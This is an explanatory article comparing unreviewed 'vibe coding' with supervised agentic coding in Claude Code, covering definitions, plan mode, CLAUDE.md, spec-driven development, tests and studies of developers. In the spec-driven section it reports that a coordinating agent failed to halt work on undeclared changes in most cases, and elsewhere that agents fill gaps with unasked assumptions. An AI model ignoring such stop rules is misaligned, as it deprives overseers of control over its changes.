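# Agentic coding with Claude Code and vibe coding: supervised agent work compared with unreviewed code generation

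## What do "vibe coding" and "agentic coding" mean, and where is the line between them?

Vibe coding means building software with a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, without reading the code it writes. The person tells the model what the program should do, runs whatever it produces, and judges the result by how it behaves. In agentic coding, a coding agent carries out a software task over many steps. The agent is an LLM in a program that lets it read files, edit them and run commands. How closely people supervise the agent varies a great deal.

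Vibe coding and agentic coding overlap. Claude Code, a coding agent that the AI company Anthropic released in February 2025, can build a game for a hobbyist who never opens its files, or prepare changes that two engineers read line by line before any customer runs them. Writers have treated the two terms as opposites, as synonyms, and as points on a spectrum, so a claim that "vibe coding is dangerous" means little unless we know how the speaker is using the term.

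### What a coding agent does

In *What is agentic engineering?*, the software engineer Simon Willison settled on the definition "Agents run tools in a loop to achieve a goal." A tool is an action that the surrounding program makes available to the model, such as searching a folder or changing a file. The program sends the model the user's request and a list of tools. The model responds with a call to one of them, the program carries it out and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the goal is met or the model stops. For a coding agent, the decisive tool is the one that runs code, because it lets the agent find out when what it has just written does not work and try again.

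In an example from Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a user asks Claude Code to fix a bug in a program's login code. The agent searches for the relevant files, reads several of them, makes coordinated edits across them, runs tests to check the fix and, if asked, commits the change (records it in the project's history). Older assistants that complete code inside an editor have access only to the file the programmer has open. Claude Code runs in a terminal (a text window for typing commands), in code editors, as a desktop app and in a browser, according to Anthropic's *Overview*.

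An invented example helps explain the remaining terms. A neighbourhood tool library has a small web app where members log in with an email address and password to reserve tools. When members forget their passwords, the volunteer who looks after the site resets them by hand. She wants a password-reset link on the login page. A member would enter an email address, and the app would email them a link to a page for choosing a new password.

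Adding this means changing several files. The *diff* lists the lines that the change adds and removes, and people usually review code by reading it. A *test* is a short piece of code that runs part of the app and compares the result with the expected one. One test might request a reset link, use it and confirm that the new password works, while another might confirm that the app refuses the same link a second time. The author of a change usually submits it as a *pull request* (PR), a proposal that others can question or reject. *Continuous integration* (CI) automatically builds the app and runs the tests on every pull request. Someone then *merges* the pull request into the team's shared code, and if it causes problems, someone can *revert* (undo) it.

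Claude Code can do most of this itself. When tests fail, it reads the errors, edits the code and reruns the tests until they pass, and it can also monitor CI results and commit fixes for failures there, according to Anthropic's *Claude Code*. It can open the pull request and write its description, including a note that Claude Code generated the change. Real Python's *Claude Code* notes that the tool displays diffs for review but can also run unattended, through tasks started by a mention in Slack or scheduled jobs that can run on Anthropic's machines. An agent can therefore take the tool library's reset link from a one-sentence request to a finished pull request with no person involved in between. Whether anyone then reads the diff is a separate decision, and most of the argument about terms is about that decision.

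### Karpathy's description of vibe coding

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI and former head of AI at Tesla, coined "vibe coding" in a post on X in early February 2025, about three weeks before Claude Code came out. Willison (2025) reprinted the post in full in *Not all AI-assisted programming is vibe coding (but vibe coding rocks)*. Karpathy described a way of working in which one could "forget that the code even exists". He used Composer, a feature of the AI code editor Cursor, and mostly spoke to it instead of typing. He asked for changes as small as halving the padding on a sidebar because he said he was too lazy to find the right line himself.

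When he coded this way, he accepted every change the tool offered and no longer read the diffs. He pasted error messages back in without comment, which usually fixed the problem. He let the code grow past what he could follow without reading it for a while. If a bug remained, he worked around it or asked for random changes until it went away.

Accepting everything, skipping the diffs and pasting errors back are habits a person can stop at any time. But they result in code that its owner no longer fully understands, and that code remains even if the owner becomes more careful.

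Karpathy wrote that vibe coding was "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects" and still rather amusing, but he did not recommend it for serious work. Willison's *Semantic Diffusion* (March 2025) quotes a reply in which Karpathy said he rarely worked entirely this way. More often he still looked at the code, added complexity slowly and tried to learn how the pieces worked. He was also a very experienced programmer who could have read the code whenever he chose, unlike many of the people who took up the term.

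### How the term spread and loosened

Sarkar and Drosos (2025), in *Vibe coding*, counted 185 words in the post and contrasted it with earlier philosophies of programming, such as Donald Knuth's "literate programming", which had books to explain them. Such a short post left many questions open, such as whether it was still vibe coding if one edited a line by hand or typed the prompts instead of dictating them.

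Within weeks, the *New York Times* and the *Guardian* had written about vibe coding. In September 2025, Cambridge Dictionary's *New words* (2025) listed it as prompting an AI to generate programs, with the user's attention on the intended result and not on how the code achieves it. This is close to Karpathy's sense but leaves out whether anyone reads the code. In November, Collins Dictionary made it the Word of the Year (Euronews, 2025). The Collins definition is far wider and covers AI prompted in natural language "to assist with the writing of computer code" (Kolirin, *‘Vibe coding’ named Collins Dictionary’s Word of the Year*). On that wording, a programmer who asks a chatbot for one function, checks every line and rewrites half would be vibe coding.

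In March 2025, Willison had already complained that people were using "vibe coding" for any code an LLM helped write, and he blamed readers who hadn't finished Karpathy's post. He called this "semantic diffusion", a phrase the software author Martin Fowler coined in 2006 for the way a well-defined word loses its precise meaning as it spreads among people who never saw the definition. Twenty years after coining the phrase, Fowler applied it to vibe coding himself.

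### Competing definitions

Much of the disagreement is about which feature defines vibe coding. For one group of writers, it is the absence of review. Willison defines vibe coding as "building software with an LLM without reviewing the code it writes". If a person has reviewed the model's code, tested it thoroughly and could explain it to someone else, he considers the result ordinary software development. Fowler (2026), in *Vibe Coding*, describes it as prompting, trying the program out and prompting again without looking at any of the code. He observes that many programmers now let LLMs write all their code but review it and care about its internal structure, and he calls this "agentic programming". *Vibe coding*, a glossary entry from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body for the security of open source software, excludes code that a human has reviewed from its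 definition.

A broader usage of "vibe coding" covers all programming done mainly through prompts. Communications of the ACM's *Catching the Vibe of Vibe Coding* presents the practice as a shift from writing exact syntax to describing a program in plain English, the latest step in a history that runs from machine code through FORTRAN. Sarkar and Drosos also defined the term broadly, counting work as vibe coding whenever the programmer called it that, because they wanted to see what people who used the term actually did.

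The researchers selected five videos, about eight and a half hours long in total, from 35 recordings of coding sessions. In them, programmers worked on realistic projects and talked through their thinking. These self-described vibe coders did look at the code, which fits poorly with the strict definitions. They scanned it quickly, tried the application, sometimes edited by hand, and came to trust the tool through repeated checking rather than by accepting everything. Five videos from the spring of 2025 are a small sample, and none shows a person without programming experience, who would have had little choice but to skip the code. Still, the videos suggest that even among people who embraced the label, pure vibe coding was less common than the label implies.

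*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two by how autonomous the agent is, not by whether anyone reviews the code. It describes vibe coding as a workflow in which developers guide the AI by hand, step by step, and agentic coding as one in which the agent plans, executes, tests and iterates with minimal human intervention. This difference is real, but it classifies some cases oddly. Someone who leaves Claude Code running unattended and publishes the result unread is doing agentic coding by this definition, even though they paid less attention to the code than Karpathy did. Someone who prompts for one function at a time and studies each one is vibe coding. Review is also part of the paper's own material, which consists of pull requests made with Claude Code, each of which a person could merge or close.

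A 2026 review of academic and practitioner writing found no agreed definition either. The definition based on review is the most useful for judging risk, because a flaw in unread code does the same harm whether the code came from fifty small prompts or one large one. The definition based on autonomy also becomes outdated as tools change. Sarkar and Drosos already count Cursor, the tool in Karpathy's original post, as agentic.

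### "Agentic engineering"

Professionals who read their agents' code wanted a name for their work that did not suggest they were improvising. Willison had tried "vibe engineering". Addy Osmani, an engineer who writes on AI-assisted development, thought the word "vibe" had too many bad associations. In *Agentic Engineering* (2026), he imagined how a chief technology officer would react to hearing that someone was vibe engineering the payment system. He preferred "agentic engineering", which Karpathy had proposed that same week.

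Karpathy made his proposal in a post of 4 February 2026, a year after his original post on vibe coding. gu-log's *Vibe Coding Turns One* (2026) reproduces the later post. He recalled that models in early 2025 were weak enough that vibe coding was mostly good for fun projects and demos, and it "almost worked". Since then, programming through agents had become a default for professionals, "except with more oversight and scrutiny". His favourite name for this was "agentic engineering". He chose "agentic" because 99% of the time people now direct agents instead of writing the code themselves, and "engineering" because doing it well takes a learnable skill. The phrase caught on quickly. Later that month, the Chinese AI company Z.ai announced its GLM-5 model under the title "From Vibe Coding to Agentic Engineering", as Willison noted.

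In an on-stage interview transcribed as Sequoia Capital's *Andrej Karpathy* (2026), Karpathy distinguished vibe coding from agentic engineering by purpose. He said vibe coding lets anyone make some software, while agentic engineering preserves the quality standards of professional software. Developers may work faster, but they remain responsible for the result and can't excuse security holes because an agent wrote the code. For Osmani, an agentic engineer writes a plan before prompting, reviews each diff as strictly as a colleague's, tests relentlessly, and keeps responsibility for the running system. He places vibe coding and agentic engineering at opposite ends of a spectrum, with "AI-assisted engineering" in between.

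A single line cannot separate all the cases, though, because how much an agent does by itself and how much people check its work can change independently. Both increase greatly in the move from Karpathy's habits of early 2025 to agentic engineering. But in the same interview, Karpathy described giving the agent more to do while he stopped checking its work. He said he had been using Claude Code and similar tools for about a year, correcting them now and then, until around December 2025 the code began to come out fine. He asked for more, could not remember when he had last corrected anything, trusted the system more and more, "and then I was vibe coding".

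### Two scales in place of one line

It is clearer to ask two questions about any piece of work: how much the agent does alone between human interventions, and how much of its output anyone checks before people rely on it. The answers are independent because checking can come after the agent has finished. For example, a developer may leave an agent alone for three hours and then spend a day reviewing its diff.

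Trying out a program is a form of checking, so vibe-coded software is partly checked, but only for the behaviour somebody happens to try. For example, Karpathy's MenuGen, an app that turns a photograph of a restaurant menu into pictures of the dishes, had users sign in with a Google account and buy credits through the payment service Stripe. His agent matched purchases to accounts by email address, so anyone who used different addresses for the two would have paid and received nothing. A tester who used one address for both would not have seen the problem, but someone reading the matching code could have asked why it did not use a permanent user ID. Automated tests cover more than a few clicks do, but only the cases their writer thought to include. Code is most thoroughly checked when tests and CI have run and a person who understands the code has read the whole diff.

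Four cases mark out the corners.

| | Little checked beyond trying the program | Code read and tested |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent does little alone** | Small requests one after another, every change accepted unread, as in Karpathy's 2025 post | The model writes each piece; the programmer reads, tests and understands it before asking for the next |
| **Agent does much alone** | Claude Code builds a whole feature in bypass mode and nobody opens the code | Claude Code builds a whole feature and opens a pull request; CI runs and a reviewer reads the diff before merging |

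Both cases in the "little checked" column are vibe coding, including the one that uses Claude Code, an agentic tool. That case runs in bypass mode, which turns off the permission requests Claude Code otherwise makes before certain actions. Bypass mode makes the case more autonomous, but it is vibe coding because nobody reads the code; a developer could use the same mode and review every line afterwards. In the other column, the programmer who proceeds piece by piece is using the model "as a typing assistant", as Willison put it in March 2025. The pull request that both CI and a reviewer have checked comes from a supervised agent workflow, which is agentic coding with set points where a person or an automatic check can stop or correct the work.

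Much real work falls between the corners. Rick Brewster, who has developed the image editor Paint.NET for more than 20 years, wanted it to run on Wine, software that lets Windows programs run on other systems. Claude wrote him a replacement for a Microsoft graphics component. It has about 180,000 lines of code, while the rest of the program has about 700,000. In a statement from September 2026 that Willison quotes, Brewster calls most of this code "vibe coded" because he could not review so much of it. But he did supervise the work. He caught the agent mishandling memory and overruled some bad design decisions, and Paint.NET uses the new component only when it runs on Wine. The agent did a great deal alone, and Brewster's checking was partial and focused on what worried him most. OpenSSF's rule that human-reviewed code is not vibe coded doesn't settle this case, because it does not specify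 how much review is enough.

Willison has run into the same difficulty with his own rule. In 2025 he would not commit code to a serious project unless he could explain exactly what it did. In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like*, Willison (2026) admits that by May 2026 he no longer reviewed every line that agents wrote for him, even in production software, which other people depend on. For a routine job, such as code that fetches records from a database and returns them in a standard format, he has Claude Code write the code with tests and documentation and expects it to be right. He compares this to relying on another team's image-resizing service, whose code he would read only if it caused problems. But he acknowledges that Claude Code, unlike a team, has no reputation to lose and cannot be held accountable for its mistakes. He also worries that each time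 unread code works, he becomes more likely to trust the agent at the wrong moment. On the two scales, the agent has a fair amount of autonomy, and the code is checked by automated tests but only partly read. That description is easier to settle on, and more informative, than a choice between the labels "vibe coding" and "agentic engineering".

### The password-reset link, built both ways

The volunteer at the tool library could use Claude Code for either practice. If she vibe codes the reset link, she switches on bypass mode and asks for the feature in one sentence. A few minutes later the agent reports that it is ready. She requests a reset for her own account, the message arrives, the new password works, and she puts the new version online that evening. She does not know whether the link can be reused, whether it expires, or whether a stranger could use the page to find out which email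 addresses belong to members.

In a supervised workflow, she starts in plan mode, where the agent studies the code and proposes a plan before it may edit anything. The plan does not mention expiry, so she adds that each link must expire after an hour and work only once. The agent writes the feature and tests for both rules, asking her permission before it runs certain commands, and opens a pull request. CI runs all the app's tests. A second volunteer, a professional programmer, reads the diff and notices that the page replies differently to a member's address and one it does not recognise. He asks for the same reply in both cases, the agent makes the change, CI runs again, and he merges the pull request.

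## How does planning differ?

The tool-library volunteer's two versions of the password-reset link differed before the agent had written any code. In one she typed a sentence and waited, and in the other she read a proposed plan and changed it. Vibe coders plan too, but they make many of their decisions after seeing what the model has built, and they leave the decisions they don't notice to the model.

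### Planning by looking at results

In most of the sessions that Sarkar and Drosos studied, the programmer had a goal before writing the first prompt. One developer, who was building a job-application site for international students, had already chosen the main software components, the login method and a way to charge users. Other requirements emerged along the way, and in every session the programmer's ideas grew beyond the original one. Another developer tried his chat application and only then found that it needed a stop button. The job-site developer removed a completion-rate box that the AI had added and noticed that the login button was missing.

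Some requests were deliberately vague. The chat developer said he started with "very dumb questions" and added detail if the model misinterpreted them. A wrong guess takes little effort to correct when it is obvious on the screen. For example, one more sentence can fix a missing button.

A wrong guess that looks acceptable can do more harm. In another video, a user building an exchange-rate app asked for historical rates, intending rates over a range of dates. The model built a date picker for a single day, and the user accepted it. Later the user explicitly asked for a date range elsewhere in the app, but the new code still fetched one day. Sarkar and Drosos call this "context momentum", meaning that early results influence what the model produces next, which makes a project's direction harder to change. The user linked the two failures, but nobody tested that explanation.

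The job-site developer had a separate tool write a project plan, reviewed it, and gave the work to Cursor one phase at a time. Osmani says vibe coders skip the written plan and that this is where projects go wrong, but that is too simple for the people in the videos, who could all program. A person who can't program may not know that they have to choose a login method.

### A supervised start in Claude Code

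Anthropic recommends four phases for work with Claude Code: explore, plan, implement and commit. The volunteer begins work on the reset link by pressing Shift+Tab until plan mode appears, or by putting `/plan` before her request. Claude Code then reads files and runs commands to study the app. She might ask it how the app stores passwords and sends reservation emails.

In plan mode, Claude Code blocks edits to the app's code until the user approves a plan. However, according to Anthropic's documentation, if the user started the terminal session with bypass mode available, Claude Code instructs the model not to edit but does not block edits.

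Next she asks for a plan that names the files to change, the order of the work and the tests that will prove it. Anthropic's *Claude Code plan mode as the default starting point*, a lesson for engineers, recommends questioning the draft: what could this change break, which step is the riskiest, and what alternatives did Claude reject? The user keeps revising until an engineer who never saw the conversation could build the change from the plan alone. The volunteer can ask for corrections in the chat, or press Ctrl+G and edit the plan herself. After her corrections it reads:

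1. Add a "Forgot your password?" link to the login page. A member enters an email address and receives a link to a page for choosing a new password.
2. Each link must expire 30 minutes after the app sends it.
3. Each link must work only once.
4. The page must give the same reply whether or not the address has an account.
5. Build the code that creates and checks links first, then the two pages, then the email.
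6. Write a test for each of rules 2, 3 and 4. Do not change how members log in.

She first considered an expiry of an hour, then decided 30 minutes was plenty. The word "must" is deliberate. A practitioner quoted in *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (2026) said their team avoids "should" in instructions because an agent may treat it as optional.

Claude Code then offers her three choices. She can approve the plan and let the agent work in auto mode, where a classifier reviews its actions. She can approve it and check each edit herself, or she can send it back for more planning. Users who check edits one at a time can start approving them out of habit. They approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Shift+Tab, which switches plan mode on, also approves the plan if the approval prompt is open, so users can approve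 a plan by accident.

After approving a six-point plan, she can have it built in stages. She asks for the link-checking code and its tests first, and looks at the result before moving on to the pages. If the work departs from the plan, Anthropic's lesson advises updating the saved plan in the same commit as the code, so that a later reviewer compares the change with what the team last agreed.

For a larger feature, Anthropic suggests having Claude interview the user first and write up the answers as a specification, then starting a fresh session to build from it. The fresh session helps because a long interview takes up space in the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once, and performance falls as the window fills. Anthropic advises skipping the plan when a change is so small that "you could describe the diff in one sentence."

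### What a one-line request leaves to the model

If she had typed only "Add a password-reset link to the login page," she would have made one of the four decisions about behaviour below. Quickly testing the link with her own email address would not show her how the model had made the other three.

| Decision | Settled by the one-line request? | What one quick trial shows |
|---|---|---|
| The login page has a reset link | Yes | The link is there and works |
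| The link expires after 30 minutes | No | It works either way, because she clicks at once |
| The link works only once | No | It works either way, unless she clicks it again |
| The reply is the same for every address | No | She sees one reply and has nothing to compare it with |

A good model may get all three open rules right, since they are ordinary precautions. It may also choose an expiry of 24 hours, which is defensible, but she didn't know she had left that decision open. *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* points out that agents often fill gaps with their own assumptions and have trouble recognising that information is missing. Auto mode encourages this by nudging Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions.

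Code review can still catch a bad guess, as it did with the differing replies, but by then the agent has to change finished code. Adding a line to the plan takes less work, provided somebody thinks of it.

### How experienced developers planned in 2025

In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) studied how developers with at least three years of professional experience use agents. Between August and October 2025, they watched 13 developers at work and surveyed 99 others.

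The researchers found 12 of the 13 participants through their networks and one by referral. Each participant worked on their own task for 45 minutes while thinking aloud, then answered questions for half an hour. For the survey, the researchers searched GitHub for people who had contributed to, bookmarked or copied projects related to AI, including Cursor and Claude Code. They emailed 4,141 of them and received 249 responses, a rate of 6%. After removing people who did not qualify and five responses that seemed to be AI-generated, they had 99 left.

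Eleven of the 13 observed developers had something to design, and two were only debugging. Eight of the eleven wrote their plans themselves, two revised the agent's draft, and one wrote a plan and asked the agent to polish it.

They also handed the work over in small pieces. Two developers had built plans of about 70 steps with their agents, but neither had the agent carry out more than six steps at a time. Across the group, the median was 1.8 steps per prompt. One developer laid out three steps for a scoring feature in an annotation tool, then ended the prompt by asking for only the first.

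Nine of the 13, all working within their own expertise, carefully reviewed every change the agent made. Three others, working on unfamiliar tasks, did not necessarily read the code but watched the agent's decisions and the program's output. Two of these three refused software packages that the agent tried to install. The last wrote his code himself and used the agent to explain the existing program.

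One of the three developers who did not review the diffs used one of the 70-step plans to build a login system. This developer always reviewed the plan and had the agent carry out a few steps at a time, then checked the result mainly by using the program. So careful planning does not guarantee that anyone reads the code. That session is closer to the strict definition of vibe coding than the paper's title suggests.

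The survey results support the observations, but less strongly. Fifty of the 99 respondents mentioned driving the requirements or design themselves, although the researchers had not asked about control. On average, respondents felt they had to modify the agent's code about half the time, and they disagreed over whether agents are suited to high-level planning.

These results come from a particular group of developers. Huang and colleagues sought survey respondents who were interested in AI tools, and most of the people they emailed never replied. One might expect enthusiasts to give agents more freedom than their colleagues do, which makes their insistence on control more striking. But people who answer a survey about their methods may also be unusually careful about them. The researchers chose the 13 observed developers because their workplaces required AI tools. These developers knew they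 were being watched, and one 45-minute session cannot show how they work when they are tired. Twelve of the 13 observed developers and 97 of the 99 survey respondents were men. The researchers also did not compare the quality of planned and unplanned work, so the study shows that these developers valued control but not whether it improved their work. Huang and colleagues expected better agents to reduce the need for line-by-line review, and Willison's account of his own habits in 2026 fits that expectation.

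### CLAUDE.md: instructions that carry over

An approved plan covers one change. Instructions for every change go into CLAUDE.md, a plain text file that Claude Code loads at the start of each session, because context from the previous session doesn't otherwise carry over. If a project has no CLAUDE.md, Claude Code can read AGENTS.md, the equivalent file for other coding agents.

Anthropic recommends filling CLAUDE.md with facts that hold in every session, such as build and test commands, naming conventions, the project's layout, and "always do X" rules. A line is worth adding when Claude makes the same mistake twice, or when a reviewer catches a mistake caused by missing information about the project. The tool library's file might give the command that runs the tests, name the folder with the email templates, and forbid writing reset links to the app's logs. Lines should be concrete enough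 to check, so "Run `npm test` before committing" is better than "Test your changes". Anthropic's target is under 200 lines because the model follows longer files less reliably.

Even a well-written instruction in CLAUDE.md is only guidance. Claude Code passes the file to the model as a message in the conversation, and the model tries to comply. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* warns that there is "no guarantee of strict compliance", especially when instructions are vague or in conflict. If two instructions contradict each other, the model may pick one arbitrarily.

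Research on other written instructions suggests how large the gap can be. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026) cites a benchmark that gives coding agents constraints such as which parts of a program they may change and in what order they must work. The best system met about 70% of the individual constraints, and only 19% of tasks met all of them. An outdated CLAUDE.md can also do harm because the model follows it. In another study the paper cites, with 320 runs of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, agents that had no corrective instruction followed an outdated instruction file over the existing code in 90% of their choices.

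A rule that must hold every time belongs in a *hook*, a script that Claude Code runs automatically at a fixed point, regardless of the model's output. The volunteer could write one that blocks any edit to the folder containing changes to the member database.

### Spec-driven development

Some teams go further and make a written specification the main document of the project. In *spec-driven development*, developers and agents write down what the software must do, usually followed by a technical plan and a list of tasks, before the agent writes code. GitHub's Spec Kit, Amazon's Kiro and the open source tool OpenSpec provide templates for these documents. Claude Code's plan mode needs no template, and its plan can be thrown away after the change, whereas many advocates of spec-driven development want the specification to be kept for as long as the software is in use.

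Díaz, Gayoso and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering*, make the case for spec-driven development in teams. They describe the specification as a contract between people and agents, from which the agents derive code, tests and documentation. They argue that vibe coding leaves the reasons for a change in a chat that hardly anyone keeps, so reviewers have only the code to go on, and developers who leave take the explanation with them. Their argument is conceptual and relies mostly on practitioners' reports. They present it as a first step towards a consensus, and knew of no peer-reviewed study that had measured the effects of spec-driven development as a team practice.

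Monperrus (2026), in *Bootstrapping Coding Agents*, goes further and claims that the specification is the program and that the code can be regenerated from it. He had a language model write a 926-word specification for a coding agent. Claude Code built a working agent from it, and that agent built another from the same document. The experiment shows that a specification of a page or two can be enough for a small program of a familiar kind. A business application with ten years of special cases would be a much harder test.

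Another experiment, *SpecFirst* (2026), compared agents with and without a specification. To produce the specification, one agent investigated how a program should behave and recorded its findings in a file before a second agent wrote the code. Every model tried passed a larger share of tests this way than when it started coding directly. The agents that started coding directly stopped with turns left because they believed they had finished, though they had a poorer understanding of what the program had to do.

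Abdo and Brom tested a much stricter process in Claude Code, in which the user approved the specification, the plan and the task list separately. An agent carrying out a task could change only the files listed for that task. They ran nine features through the process themselves, and five of these produced books, a research dossier or a paper instead of software. The agents completed every planned task for five of the nine features, and 288 of 581 planned tasks overall. There was no comparison group, so these figures can't show whether the process helped.

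Their logs are more informative about the documents and rules. In 15 of 20 planning documents, a reviewing agent's first pass reported at least one defect serious enough to need fixing before the document went to the user. The agents that carried out tasks mostly kept to the files listed for them. The coordinating agent was supposed to stop work when checks found changes that no task had declared, but it did so in only four of 11 cases. Like those in a CLAUDE.md file, its instructions worked only if the model followed them.

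### Do specifications repay the effort?

The usual objection is that long specifications take time to write and then become outdated. Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) provide the broadest evidence on this in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*. They interviewed 21 practitioners, eight of whom had built tools for the practice, and analysed Reddit discussions and 266 active public projects. One team on Reddit reported that working from specifications took about twice as long as direct prompting and used two to three times as many tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge. After months, the team could not prove that the code was better. Most interviewees found agents more reliable with specifications, but they could not separate that effect from improvements in the models.

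Agarwal and colleagues distinguish two ways that specification and code stop matching. If the volunteer specifies 30 minutes and the agent builds a link that lasts 60, the agent has drifted from the specification. If the library later decides on 60 and nobody updates the document, the specification has decayed, and the next agent to read it may treat the 60 in the code as an error and change it back to 30.

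It is hard to measure how often specifications decay. About 81% of the specification files in the public projects had only one recorded change, but that count misses edits made before a file moved, and a file that never changed may still be accurate. In the student projects examined in *Is This Code Mine?* (2026), people or agents edited only 12% of specifications after coding began. That suggests a habit of writing a specification once and leaving it, though a course project has less time to change than a product does.

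Supporters reply that the extra planning saves rework later, and that not everything needs a specification. Most practitioners in the study used specifications selectively, mainly for large new features, and prompted the agent directly for bugs and small fixes. How quickly a specification goes out of date also depends on what it contains. Nearly 78% of the specifications included implementation details, often function or file names, which change whenever someone reorganises the code. Agarwal and colleagues recommend keeping the intended behaviour in the lasting document and treating technical details as part of a single change. For the reset link, the three rules would stay, and the order of work could be deleted once the code was merged. Tests for those rules also help. If a later change makes the link last 60 minutes, a test fails, though somebody still has to decide whether the code or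 the rule is wrong.

This seems a good answer for behaviour that a team can state briefly and test. It is weaker for a large system in which one small change affects ten other specifications. Agarwal and colleagues themselves doubt that current ways of keeping specifications and code consistent will scale.

They also suggest that much of the benefit over vibe coding may come from the developer working out the goal before handing it over. If so, a short session in plan mode should help about as much as a full specification. *SpecFirst* offers some evidence against this, because an agent wrote the specification and the results still improved. To separate the effect of writing a specification from the effect of giving it to the agent, Agarwal and colleagues propose testing the same tasks under three conditions: the agent receives a specification, the developer writes one but withholds it, or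 there is none.

Many people already delegate the planning to agents along with the coding. Most of the tool users Agarwal and colleagues interviewed read specifications only in part or had other agents review them. In *Is This Code Mine?*, one student's entire instruction was "you can write the spec". If an agent writes the specification, the code and the tests, it can repeat the same misunderstanding in all three, and the tests will still pass.

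## How do iteration and verification differ?

In both practices, the tool-library volunteer finds out whether the code works through a loop in which the agent changes the code, a check turns up a fault, and the agent tries again. In vibe coding, a person checks by using the program. In a supervised workflow, the agent runs most of the checks itself, and a person looks at the result afterwards.

### The two loops, step by step

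If the volunteer vibe codes the reset link, the loop goes like this:

1. She asks for the feature, and the agent writes it.
2. She opens the app and requests a link for her own account.
3. She sees something go wrong, such as an error page where the confirmation should be.
4. She pastes the error into the chat, perhaps adding "please fix it".
5. The agent changes the code and she tries again, until the app does what she wanted.

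In the supervised version, the agent can go round the loop many times without her:

1. The agent writes the code for one stage of the plan, with a test for each rule.
2. It builds the app, which turns the source files into a program that can run. It also runs a *linter*, a tool that scans code for likely mistakes without running it.
3. It runs the tests.
4. If the look of a page matters, it opens the page in a browser, takes a screenshot and compares it with the intended design.
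5. It reads any failures, edits the code and repeats the checks. The volunteer sees the diff and the results when everything passes, or when the agent reports that it is stuck.

Each kind of check can detect some faults and miss others.

| Check | What it can catch | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| A person tries the app | A missing button, a confusing page, an email that never arrives | Anything she doesn't try, such as using the link a second time |
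| Build | Pieces of code that don't fit together | Code that runs but does the wrong thing |
| Linter | Suspicious patterns, such as a value that the code computes and never uses | A link that never expires |
| Tests | A broken rule that somebody wrote a test for | A broken rule that nobody wrote a test for |
| Screenshot comparison | A button that has slipped off the edge of a phone screen | Whether pressing the button changes the password |

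The vibe-coding loop depends on a person seeing the faults. A reset link that works twice produces no error message to paste, so the loop ends with the fault still in the code. The supervised loop can find such faults if someone has written a check for the rule they break. It is worse at revealing that a feature is awkward or missing, so someone should still try the program. No test of the existing features would have shown the chat developer that he needed a stop button.

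In practice the two loops overlap. Claude Code may run a project's tests even when the prompt doesn't mention them, so a vibe coder can get part of the supervised loop, though she won't know which rules the tests cover.

### A test that uses the same link twice

An automated test of rule 3 in the volunteer's plan, that each link must work only once, could do the following:

1. Create a test member and request a reset link.
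2. Use the link to choose a first new password.
3. Use the same link again to choose a second one.
4. Check that the app refuses the second attempt.
5. Check that the member can log in with the first password and not with the second.

The last step is needed because faulty code could display a refusal and still change the password. To check the 30-minute rule, the test sets the app's clock forward by 31 minutes instead of waiting.

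A volunteer who can't read test code can still find out whether a test works. She can have the agent remove the single-use rule from a spare copy of the app and run the test there. If the test still passes, it isn't testing the rule.

### How vibe coders test and debug

The programmers in the videos that Sarkar and Drosos analysed commonly pasted errors back to the AI. The developer of the job-application site copied error messages from the browser into Cursor and added "Please fix it", and a developer adding features to a gaming website asked the AI to find the problem and fix it.

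When that wasn't enough, most of them turned to ordinary debugging. The chat developer read the browser's error messages, guessed at a cause, and made the program print out what it was doing to test his guess. Then he told the model what to change. Only one programmer, who was making an animated diagram, declined to try fixing an error himself, and he did so to stay faithful to Karpathy's post.

Even so, their checks were sometimes cursory. The chat developer once accepted a large set of changes within two seconds, and he skipped a test he could have run, saying "let's just wing it". Sarkar and Drosos point out that he was performing for an audience and had to keep the video moving, so he may be more careful in private.

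People with less programming experience have less knowledge to rely on. In *Exploring Student-AI Interactions in Vibe Coding*, Geng, Mulla and colleagues (2025) observed 19 students at a North American university, nine from an introductory programming course and ten from an advanced software engineering course. Each student had an hour to build a budgeting app in Replit, a browser-based tool that doesn't show the code unless the user asks for it. The researchers then labelled the students' actions in recordings of the sessions.

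About 64% of the students' labelled actions involved testing the prototype by using it. But 1,067 of those 1,164 actions were ordinary uses, such as entering a typical expense. Only 26 tried something unusual, such as a negative amount or an empty field, and the rest were page reloads. No student wrote or ran a unit test, which is an automated test of one small part of a program. Of the students' prompts, 61% asked the AI to deal with a fault.

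The advanced students differed from the beginners mainly in how they described faults. On average, about 29% of the beginners' prompts gave the AI almost no useful information ("it's still not working"), compared with 8% for the advanced students. Seven of the ten advanced students referred to specific code in a prompt, as did one of the nine beginners. Nine of the advanced students read at least some of the code, compared with four of the beginners.

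Geng and colleagues suggest that many students never got as far as testing unusual inputs because basic features kept breaking, so carelessness alone doesn't explain the count of 26. The students also had one hour, no real users, and the AI models of 2025. Code from a newer model would probably break less often, which would leave more time to test unusual inputs but give people less reason to look for problems.

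### When the loop doesn't converge

Four of the 19 students restarted their projects from scratch after running into bugs they couldn't fix by prompting. Three wanted to simplify their requests, including one who had "asked the Replit to do way too many things" at once. The fourth repeated the original request but asked for a software framework they already knew.

The results can get worse as a loop like this continues. An error message shows where the program failed, which may be far from the cause, so the agent may patch the symptom. The patch stays in the code and the failed attempt stays in the conversation, where both influence what the model writes next. Here, the context momentum that Sarkar and Drosos described harms the user's work.

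Long sessions can also lose details of early instructions, because Claude Code summarises the older parts of a conversation when the context window fills up. If the volunteer said at the start that the agent must not change how members log in, that condition may be gone by the fortieth message. Neither observational study measured how often this happens. Two of the programmers in the videos discarded context on purpose. The diagram maker opened a new chat before starting on the animation, and the job-site developer closed all his tabs between phases.

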